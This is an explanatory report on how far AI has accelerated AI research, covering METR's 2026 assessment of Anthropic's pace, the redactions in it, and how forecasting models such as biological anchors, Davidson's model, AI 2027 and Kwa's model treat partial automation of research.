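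Uplift could differ at other labs, and OpenAI's survey points to the lower part of the range. But OpenAI's agents have quickly become more reliable and more widely used, which suggests that any figure from mid-2026 is already somewhat out of date. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October is also consistent with a higher uplift by then. No survey or code count from the last months of 2026 shows how much higher, so a forecaster starting from December should use 2 to 3 as a baseline and leave more room for higher values than for lower ones.

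## Has AI made AI progress as a whole faster?

A higher labor uplift speeds up AI progress only if the extra work leads to better models. One way to check this is to compare how fast a lab's models are improving with how fast they improved when AI did less of the research. METR did this at Anthropic in autumn 2026, with what it called unprecedented access to internal data.

### Measuring pace with a capabilities index

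No single benchmark can track AI progress for long. The first models to take it fail almost every question, and within a few years the best ones answer nearly all of them. A capabilities index avoids this problem by placing many benchmarks and models on one scale. In simplified form, each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D, and

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

Here k is how steeply scores rise with ability. Statistical software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the known scores. Researchers can add a new, harder benchmark to the scale once some models have scores on both it and an older one.

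When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it estimated that its models had improved by 15.5 points a year before Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, and by 28.8 points a year since. By these estimates, progress became 1.86 times as fast.

That ratio means little unless a point is worth the same all along the scale, which is hard to ensure near the top. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and k is 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 scores 50 percent, and ten more points of ability bring it to 73 percent. Between 180 and 190, the same ten points raise its score only from 95 to 98 percent, and a few faulty questions could hide a gain of that size or create a false one. Anthropic's models are getting close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that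 the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure in public models.

An index also covers only tasks that people can grade, so it barely measures research taste or performance on projects whose goals change.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed roughly fifteen employees and examined company records of benchmark scores, staff numbers, AI use and the computing power used for training. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

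Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table shows this judgment alongside the results from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team) |
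| Index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Index, other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

By the main estimate, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before. But the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. This wider range is therefore a better guide than the confidence interval to what the index can show.

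METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. A forecaster who accepts the first reason should expect a much smaller acceleration than one who accepts the second.

The estimate also depends on where the faster period begins. Anthropic's April analysis gave an acceleration of 1.86 if the faster period began with Opus 4.5, but 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6, only a few months later. The second figure was based on very few models and mostly reflected how good Mythos Preview was.

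### A jump or a lasting change?

A single unusually good model can raise an index without changing the pace of later progress. Mowshowitz accepts that this could explain the scores of the public models alone, with one jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. The unreleased models are evidence against this explanation because their scores kept rising faster than the old trend. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

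AI progress could have jumped and changed pace at the same time. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a new slope, and found that progress after the jump was 1.63 times as fast as before. The figure rose to 1.69 after allowing ten weeks for researchers to benefit from an early version of the model. These fits use few data points, but they suggest that the size of the first Mythos model accounts for part of the estimated doubling. dprkay thinks the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently.

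### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed these details because they could help other developers speed up.

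Outsiders can therefore check only part of the conclusion. Scores for Anthropic's public models show faster progress since late 2025, even on Epoch AI's own version of the index. Outsiders cannot check the unreleased models, the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, or the claim that no bottleneck is in sight. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is useful confirmation because he has seen the data, but he also has a stake in how people see the company.

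Bot Mutiny describes other limits on the assessment. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

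The August risk report shows how much redaction can matter. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration. METR adds in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold the company had set.

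### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but considers that figure substantially uncertain. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. Several other changes could have contributed to the acceleration.

**Training compute.** If a lab starts increasing its training compute more quickly, it will get better models sooner, even if its research goes no faster. METR confidently ruled this out as the explanation for the change in pace, because training compute grew too slowly to account for it.

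**A larger model and human ideas.** In April, after interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. The model's predecessors were too weak to have helped much. This fits METR's view that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, before AI became the main cause. Opus 4.7, released days after Mythos Preview, returned to the old trend.

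**New training methods.** OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. A pseudonymous comment on METR's report, now part of the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), points out that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled then, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup, and Anthropic may have scaled up the same kind of training later.

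Even if AI has sped up AI progress, the faster pace might not last. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A lab that spends 1 percent of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold with little extra compute, but it can't do so once the share reaches 50 percent.

METR could weigh this explanation because it had data on reinforcement learning and on training compute for each stage. Others can't do so from the public report. It quotes one Anthropic researcher who favors a cause other than AI, but that cause is redacted.

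Two of the eleven researchers quoted in the report mention hiring, and one calls it probably the biggest factor. A larger staff would speed up progress without any help from AI. But labs were also hiring throughout the earlier period, so hiring would add to the acceleration only if the workforce grew faster than before or the new recruits were better.

METR's finding on training compute doesn't show whether Anthropic gave its researchers more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do so, because faster researchers have more ideas to test. If it raised experiment compute in proportion to labor uplift, labor would account for 55 percent of the gain in research speed by Greenblatt's formula. AI's share would then be 55 percent of METR's 80 percent, or 44 percent. Tadepalli also puts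 AI's share below half.

AI would still be an indirect cause of the rest if Anthropic moved the chips to research because AI had made them more useful. But the difference matters for forecasts because a lab can shift chips into research faster than its total supply grows only until research has most of them.

Developers can tune models to benchmarks by training on tasks that resemble the tests, which makes scores rise faster than general ability. A constant amount of tuning would steepen the trend equally in both periods, so tuning explains an acceleration only if Anthropic began to do more of it. METR's suggestion that Anthropic tunes less than its rivals is mild evidence against that.

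The interviews offer some direct evidence for AI's role. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because implementing a single idea took a day or two, and that with AI help they now test many more. This account matches how AI ought to speed up progress, but it doesn't show whether AI's share is 80 percent or 40 percent.

### Turning METR's figures into a progress multiplier

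A doubled pace doesn't mean a progress multiplier of 2. If the pace is 2 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the other causes would have raised it to 1.2 without AI. The multiplier is 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation for other values gives:

| Pace compared with the earlier period | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% | AI's share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
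| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

These multipliers may be slightly too low, because the earlier pace already reflected some AI help in 2024 and 2025, which the calculation doesn't count.

### Cotra's inference to labor uplift

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She used the doubled pace to estimate, in three steps, how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become.

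The first step is to convert the speed-up in overall progress into a speed-up in algorithmic progress. Suppose effective compute used to double three times a year, twice through better algorithms and once through larger training runs. If the pace doubles to six doublings a year and larger training runs still supply one, algorithms must supply five, 2.5 times as many as before. If algorithms and training runs used to contribute equally, algorithmic progress must be 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

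This step assumes that algorithms accounted for half to two-thirds of past progress and that faster researchers can speed up all of that share. If half of measured algorithmic progress came from using known algorithms at larger scale, as Forethought's figures suggest, the other half would have to be 4 times as fast.

The second step estimates labor uplift from the speed of algorithmic research. Cotra gives labor and experiment compute equal weight and assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. If compute stays on its old trend, research speed is then the square root of labor uplift, so making research 2 to 3 times as fast requires a labor uplift of 4 to 9 times. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of about one-third for labor, the required uplift would be 8 to 27 times. It would be smaller if Anthropic also increased its experiment compute faster than before.

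The elasticity of substitution between labor and compute matters even more. If it is 0.5 and the two have equal weights, research on the same chips could never go more than twice as fast, so no labor uplift would make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. If AI help really doubled Anthropic's overall pace without extra experiment compute, labor and compute must be easier to substitute than an elasticity of 0.5 implies. METR's finding is therefore weak evidence against the most severe compute bottlenecks.

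The third step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. It assumes that the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, so labor uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra concludes that researchers may now need an uplift of about 10, but considers much higher or lower values plausible.

How far uplift has to rise depends on the returns to software research (r) and on how long the faster pace has lasted. The next table applies the growth model from earlier to a lab whose algorithms used to triple in efficiency every year and now improve 2.5 times as fast. It keeps Cotra's equal weights and assumes that faster researchers don't duplicate one another's work.

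| Time at the faster pace | Uplift needed if r is 2.4 | Uplift needed if r is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 6 |
| 3 months | 9 | 14 |
| 6 months | 12 | 32 |

Cotra's figure of 10 is consistent with fairly high returns and a few months of AI-driven acceleration. If r is 1, which Cunningham and colleagues consider likely, the same reasoning soon requires an uplift that hardly anyone at Anthropic reports.

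Cotra notes that staff in informal Slack polls put their own speed-up at about 12x, but METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. An uplift of 10x is far above the 2x to 3x that evidence from mid-2026 supports. Some of the gap may reflect real growth, since agents improved quickly over the summer.

Most of the remaining gap between the two kinds of evidence disappears if AI caused only part of the acceleration. On Cotra's assumptions, with algorithms supplying two-thirds of progress, a multiplier of 1.7 requires an initial uplift of only about 4, and an uplift of 2 to 3 gives a multiplier of 1.3 to 1.5. A progress multiplier of about 1.5 for Anthropic in autumn 2026 is therefore compatible with both kinds of evidence, within a range of roughly 1.2 to 2. Forecasters who give more weight to evidence that only METR has seen will find values near 2 more likely.

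### Naam's case against a runaway loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published six weeks before METR's report, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially growing resources, that ideas are getting harder to find, and that the data showed no signs of acceleration.

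METR's report answers the last point for one company and one kind of task. Anthropic's scores have risen faster than before, even after allowing for training compute. The report can't show whether the loop sustains itself, because a one-time rise in research effort can also double the pace for a while. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that the loop would have to be about 1.7 times stronger than it was to sustain itself, a much smaller increase than Naam estimated. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). That is evidence against an early slowdown, though the supporting details are redacted.

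Revenue is a possible check on whether the whole industry has sped up, but totals can be misleading. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Growth in the total sped up mainly because Anthropic, which had been growing about 10-fold a year, became a larger part of it relative to OpenAI, which had been growing about 3- to 4-fold a year.

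After METR's report, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time on benchmarks and in real work. An extrapolation from index scores gave 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, while estimates from company records were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of that gap comes from comparing different models, but for the same models, benchmarks still gave lengths 33 to 41 times too high.

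METR could be right about how quickly task lengths double even if there is a large gap between the benchmark tasks and the real tasks that AI can do. If the real tasks were always one-thirtieth as long, both lengths would double at the same rate. Naam's stronger evidence is that the gap widened between June and October, because OpenAI's agents improved more slowly on real work than the extrapolations predicted. But a shift toward harder tasks may have hidden some improvement, and the OpenAI and Google records don't cover Anthropic.

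METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks and says the link to broader ability is uncertain, so this objection remains open. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Success rates on Anthropic researchers' real tasks, sorted by task length as OpenAI's are, would show whether the company's benchmark gains carry over to the work of building its next model.

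## How do forecasting models count partial automation?

To predict when AI will reach a milestone, a forecaster needs to estimate how much progress the milestone requires and how fast AI is progressing toward it. Some forecasting models ignore AI's help with research when estimating the speed of progress. Those that include it differ in their estimates of how much AI speeds up research while people still do part of the work.

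### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report treated better algorithms as a trend that would continue regardless of what AI could do. Cotra first estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, using comparisons with biology such as how much computing a human brain does. She then projected the effective compute of the largest training run, which would grow as companies spent more, chips got cheaper and algorithms improved. Transformative AI would become possible once the projected compute reached the estimated requirement.

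In this model, AI that did half of all AI research in 2035 would not make algorithms improve any faster in 2036. The forecast includes AI's help with research only to the extent that it had affected the trend by 2020, which was hardly at all. The median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

That date now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a 2025 review by John Crox to explain the error. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, based mainly on one study of image recognition, but they became about three times as efficient each year. She had said she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Computing power also grew somewhat faster than she expected, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

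GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. If transformative AI needed 10^36 operations, effective compute would reach that level in 23 years at the rate Cotra expected, but in less than 13 years at the higher rate.

Leaving out partial automation explains little of this error, because AI contributed little to AI research between 2020 and 2025. A model that accounts well for AI's help with research can still be wrong by a decade if it starts from the wrong rate of progress.

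### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy extended Cotra's model and let AI change the pace of research. It covers the period when AI does only part of the work, which Davidson and Houlden's later *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* mostly leaves out.

Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned from it in 2020. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, AI can "readily" perform a task only if organizations could profitably adapt their work to it within a year. Davidson's best guess was that going from 20 to 100 percent would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, but anything from 10 times to 100 million times as much seemed plausible.

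In the simulation, AI takes over more tasks as effective compute grows. People move to the remaining tasks, research output rises, and software and chips improve faster. AI also speeds up economic growth, which leaves more money for training runs. Effective compute then grows faster still, and AI takes over more tasks.

The boost to research depends on how badly the remaining tasks hold it back:

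| Share of research tasks AI does | Smallest boost to research output | Largest boost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The smallest boost comes from Amdahl's law when AI only matches human output on each task. The largest comes from assuming unlimited AI labor and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.67 between tasks. The model reduces the gain further because software research also needs compute for experiments.

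In the simulation with Davidson's best-guess inputs, going from 20 to 100 percent of tasks automated took about 12 years without AI help and about 5 years with it. A simpler calculation, in which the automated share rises steadily as research advances and Amdahl's law sets the speed of research, shows when AI saves the most time. Going from 20 to 60 percent would take 3.6 years instead of 6, and going from 60 to 100 percent would take 1.2 years instead of 6. Most of the saving comes after AI can do 60 percent of the tasks, but more than two years of it comes before. The total time of 4.8 years is close to the simulation's result, though partly by luck, since the simulation includes many other effects.

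Davidson's median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's model with the same training requirements. Davidson estimated that help from earlier AI systems brought the date forward by about six years. That figure includes AI's contribution to chip design and economic growth, so it overstates the effect of partially automating AI research alone.

Davidson explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* that, in the model, a shorter transition from 20 to 100 percent automation makes the final milestone arrive later, if that milestone is equally hard to reach however long the transition takes. Shortening the transition by two years delays the milestone by about three years, because AI is not much use until shortly before the milestone and people have to do more of the earlier research without it.

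Davidson used the same low estimate of algorithmic progress as Cotra. When Crox put updated figures into Davidson's model, its median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten. This 13-year shift is more than twice the effect Davidson attributed to help from earlier AI.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how quickly its last stages could happen. They started from a "superhuman coder", which the scenario reaches in March 2027. With 5 percent of its computing power, a lab could run 30 of these AI coders for every human researcher it has. Each would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the lab's best human coder.

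People would still choose most of the experiments, so automation would remain partial until the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. The 2025 version of this milestone requires AI researchers that are 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as human ones, but the AI Futures Project's later version does not.

The method has three steps:

1. Estimate how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help or more chips.
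2. Estimate the progress multiplier at each milestone, counting only algorithmic progress.
3. Raise the multiplier gradually from the first value to the second, and add up how long the work takes.

For the gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a 15 percent chance that people would need no time at all. Otherwise, their median was four years. They put the multiplier at 5 at the start and 25 at the end, and raised it by the same percentage for each equal part of the work. For a gap of exactly four years, this gives:

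| Share of the work done | Progress multiplier | Time since the superhuman coder |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | none |
| 25% | 7.5 | 2.0 months |
| 50% | 11 | 3.3 months |
| 75% | 17 | 4.2 months |
| 100% | 25 | 4.8 months |

Four years of human work therefore takes less than five months. If the multiplier stayed at 5, it would take almost ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland applied the same method to two later gaps, which they estimated would take people 19 and 95 years to close. Their median estimate of the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence was about one year.

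The result depends on the multipliers, which are mostly guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster, but that researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They then estimated how much the extra coding could help in other ways:

| Effect of superhuman coders | Change in research speed |
|---|---|
| Giving most of the chips to the most promising project at any time | 1.5–3 times |
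| Running smaller experiments | 1.2–2 times |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2–2 times |
| Running more informative experiments | 1.1–1.5 times |
| Blind spots that copies of one AI have in common | 0.8–1 times |

Multiplying these effects gave a central estimate of 5.8, which they lowered to 5. A similar breakdown for the superhuman AI researcher gave a multiplier of 417. They considered this too high and relied instead on small surveys of researchers, which led to the figure of 25. Since this method gave a result they didn't believe, it is weak support for the 5 as well.

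They also argued that AI could get around Amdahl's law by choosing much more valuable experiments. That is a good reason to expect a high multiplier once AI has excellent research taste, but it gives less support to the multiplier for a superhuman coder, whose main strength is carrying out other people's ideas.

### Too much speed-up before the first milestone

The most serious criticism concerns a companion model that forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. The model interpolated in a similar way, starting from the small speed-up that AI gave in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind AI 2027, identified two errors in how the older model treated AI help.

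The older model did not properly account for diminishing returns. If AI doubled the pace of software research and then stopped improving, software efficiency in that model would grow twice as fast forever. In the growth model described earlier, the boost to growth would fade over time.

The older model also overestimated the speed-up from AI that was only partway to being a superhuman coder. In the model, AI that was halfway there, measured in powers of ten of effective compute, delivered half of the eventual speed-up on a logarithmic scale. About half of the overestimate came from a bug, and the rest came from an optimistic choice of interpolation.

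Models with the same starting and final multipliers can give different forecasts if they interpolate between them differently. Suppose the multiplier starts at 1.1 and reaches 5 after work that would take people four years. If it rises by equal percentages, it is 2.3 at the halfway point, and the work takes 1.9 years. If the automated share rises steadily and Amdahl's law applies, the multiplier is 1.8 at the halfway point, and the work takes 2.2 years. Forecasters in early 2025 had almost no data on AI that could do half of a researcher's job, so they had little basis for choosing between the curves.

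### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model covers the path from current AI to superintelligence in three stages. AI first automates coding, then research taste, and finally improves itself without needing human researchers.

The first stage starts from METR's time horizon. The model relates the horizon to effective compute, rather than extending its past growth by calendar date, and then simulates how fast effective compute will grow. AI help can then bring milestones forward without being counted twice.

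The model's first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that would let a present-day lab with no human coders go as fast as one with human coders and no AI. The AI may use up to 5 percent of the lab's computing power.

Until then, coding automation increases research effort as follows:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput is how much experimental work the lab gets through, and it depends on coding labor and experiment compute. Three assumptions limit how much AI coders can raise it:

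- Different coding tasks are strong complements, with a σ of about 0.33.
- Extra coders work in parallel, so the speed-up is only about the square root of the increase in coding labor.
- Coding labor and experiment compute are slight complements, with a σ of about 0.87.

The next table applies these assumptions to a lab with a fixed number of chips. It gives labor and compute equal weight and treats AI as infinitely fast at the tasks it has automated, so the figures are upper limits.

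| Coding tasks automated | Increase in coding labor | Equivalent speed-up of all coders | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 32 times | 5.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 99% | 1,000 times | 32 times | 4.5 times |

Automating half of the coding tasks raises research effort by at most 30 percent. Even at 90 percent, research effort only about doubles.

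### Why the new model's dates were later

Smaller speed-ups before full coding automation were the largest single reason why the new model gave later dates. The older model, with its median inputs, had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially, or in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model's median inputs gave December 2031, which is about three to five years later. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference:

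| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less effect from AI help before the superhuman coder | About 2 years |
| New estimates of other inputs, mainly for time horizons | About 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in staff and computing power | About 1 year |
| Research now needs experiment compute as well as labor | About 1 year |

The two years in the first row come from correcting the two errors described above. The last change also reduces the value of AI help.

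The forecasters' own views changed less than the model did. Before the update, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028, and Lifland's was already 2030 because he had allowed for mistakes in the older model. With Lifland's inputs, the new model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone. He moved this date to mid-2032 to allow for unknown errors and possible shortages of training data.

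### Research taste and the later stages

After the Automated Coder arrives, faster coding speeds up research less and less, because experiment compute becomes the main limit. Further acceleration has to come from better research taste, which multiplies the value of all the lab's computing. In the model, AI first replaces the researchers with the worst taste, so the lab's average taste improves slowly until AI is better than most of the staff, and then improves faster.

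The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the research taste of the lab's best human researchers. The stage's length depends on how good AI's research taste is when coding becomes automated, how fast that taste improves, and how much the automated coders help. Research is only partly automated throughout this stage.

In the third stage, progress can accelerate through better taste alone if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. This happened in 38 percent of the AI Futures Project's simulations. It did not happen with median inputs, where each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20 percent longer than the last if only taste improved. More chips and better coding could still keep progress going.

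The project estimated AI's rate of improvement in taste from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. *TasteVal* (2026) compared the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts more directly, and estimated that AI's taste has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then applied this estimate to the feedback condition of Cunningham and colleagues. The results depended heavily on full automation. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, the loop could sustain itself only under the more favorable half of the assumptions tested. It could not sustain itself under any of them if experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending.

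### Kwa's simplified model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing one of them can move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon becomes easier than the last. Kwa thought that time horizons were too poorly defined to settle its value. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), he proposed a model that has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons.

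The first equation gives the pace of software progress:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

The second gives the share of research tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

- S is software efficiency and C is computing power, so C × S is effective compute.
- L is human labor, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the other tasks, so each of these gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labor as before.
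- α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) set how much research speeds up when labor or computing power increases.
- β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in the growth model described earlier.
- E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly the share rises after that.

As effective compute grows, f approaches 1 but never reaches it. With v near the middle of Kwa's range, going from 50 to 90 percent automation takes about 500 times as much effective compute. Going from 90 to 99 percent takes another 900-fold increase.

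Kwa based the inputs on educated guesses from other models and conversations with colleagues:

| Input | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Share of research tasks automated in January 2026 | 25–50% |
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Labor's weight relative to computing power | 0.12–0.35 |
| Combined returns to labor and computing power (α + ζ) | 0.8–1 |
| Difficulty of finding ideas (β) | 0.3–1 |
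| Effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% automation | About 4.5–67 times |
| Human labor | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more slowly |

With values from the middle of these ranges, raising the automated share of tasks from 37.5 to 99 percent gives each remaining task 62.5 times as much human labor. This speeds up research by a factor of only 2.4, because labor has a low weight. In Kwa's simulations, software efficiency grows enormously but not quite exponentially, so AI help partly offsets the growing difficulty of research without causing runaway acceleration.

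The model's median date for more than 99 percent automation of AI research is late 2032 in the METR note's introduction and mid-2032 in a later passage. Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model and puts little weight on the exact date.

Kwa left out several possible sources of faster progress on purpose:

- AI never automates all of AI research.
- Doing more of one task never makes up for doing less of another.
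- Capabilities do not grow faster than exponentially unless the inputs do.

The model also doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it can't forecast how quickly AI would improve after surpassing human researchers. It leaves out AI's effects on the wider economy as well. One simplification, setting σ between labor and computing power at 1, makes the forecast slightly earlier instead, because a shortage of either then never puts a ceiling on research.

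The date depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find (β) and how quickly automation proceeds (v). It would fall after 2036 only if both were near the pessimistic end of their ranges. Labor's weight matters surprisingly little, because labor and computing power both grow fast. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

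This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Kwa's model shows that an early-2030s date doesn't require full automation, superhuman taste or faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons. But many of its assumptions come from the models whose results it matches, so the match is only weak confirmation. Kwa also notes that the model can't be usefully tested on earlier data, because AI did too little research before 2025.

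### Comparing the models

The models' original dates refer to different milestones, so the gaps between them don't directly measure how much the forecasters disagree.

| Model | Main inputs | AI help before full automation | Bottlenecks | Original output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Training requirements based on biology; trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms | Only what past trends already include | No explicit model of research bottlenecks | Transformative AI around 2050 |
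| Davidson, 2023 | Training requirements; research spending; share of tasks AI can do | Grows with effective compute and speeds up software, chips and the economy | Tasks AI can't do, experiment compute, physical capital and harder ideas | AI able to do all cognitive tasks in 2043 |
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast, April 2025 | Human-only times and progress multipliers, mostly from judgment and small surveys | Multiplier rises from 5 to 25 between superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher | Experiment compute lowers the multipliers; harder ideas lengthen the human-only times | Superintelligence about a year after a superhuman coder |
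| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Time horizons, staff, computing power and research taste | Coding automation adds labor, then AI improves research taste | Complementary coding tasks, parallel work, experiment compute and harder ideas | Automated Coder in late 2030 with Lifland's inputs |
| Kwa, February 2026 | Current automation, software progress, staff and computing power | People concentrate on a shrinking share of tasks | Amdahl's law, low weight on labor and harder ideas | More than 99% automation of AI research in late 2032 |

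## How far does partial automation move the forecast dates?

Suppose the work remaining before a milestone would take six years at the old pace. A constant progress multiplier of 1.7 cuts the wait to 6/1.7, or about 3.5 years. If the multiplier changes, a forecaster has to divide the time each part of the work would have taken at the old pace by the multiplier that applies to it, then add up the results.

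| Progress multiplier | Wait | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 6 years | none |
| 2, but only for the last year's worth of work | 5.5 years | 6 months |
| 1.7 throughout | 3.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 1.7 at first, rising by 0.5 a year | 2.6 years | 3.4 years |

A multiplier that starts at 1.7 and rises by 0.5 a year reaches 3.0 by the time the work is finished and averages about 2.3. Doubling the pace for only the last year's worth of work saves six months. Even an unlimited multiplier on that last part would save only one year, because the first five years of work would still take five years.

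If AI's help with research stops growing, the multiplier shrinks as ideas get harder to find, and the wait is between 3.5 and 6 years.

### The argument about eight-hour tasks

According to a 2025 argument against very early dates, AI that can complete self-contained engineering tasks of about eight hours with a 50% success rate might make research engineers twice as fast. Overall AI progress would then be only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because it also depends on other research labor, experiment compute and larger training runs. If engineers worked four times as fast, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast.

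A multiplier of 1.15 over four of the six remaining years brings the forecast date forward by about six months, as does doubling the pace for the last year's worth of work. AI could therefore transform engineers' daily work years before it moved the forecast date much.

Other forecasters expected partial automation to bring full automation forward considerably, because AI would keep improving after it could do eight-hour tasks. Suppose a milestone is five years of work away. The multiplier rises from 1.05 now to 3.6 at the milestone, and the part above 1 grows by a fixed percentage per unit of work. The milestone then arrives after 3.4 years instead of five. The multiplier stays below 2 for the first three years, but about half of the time saved comes from that period.

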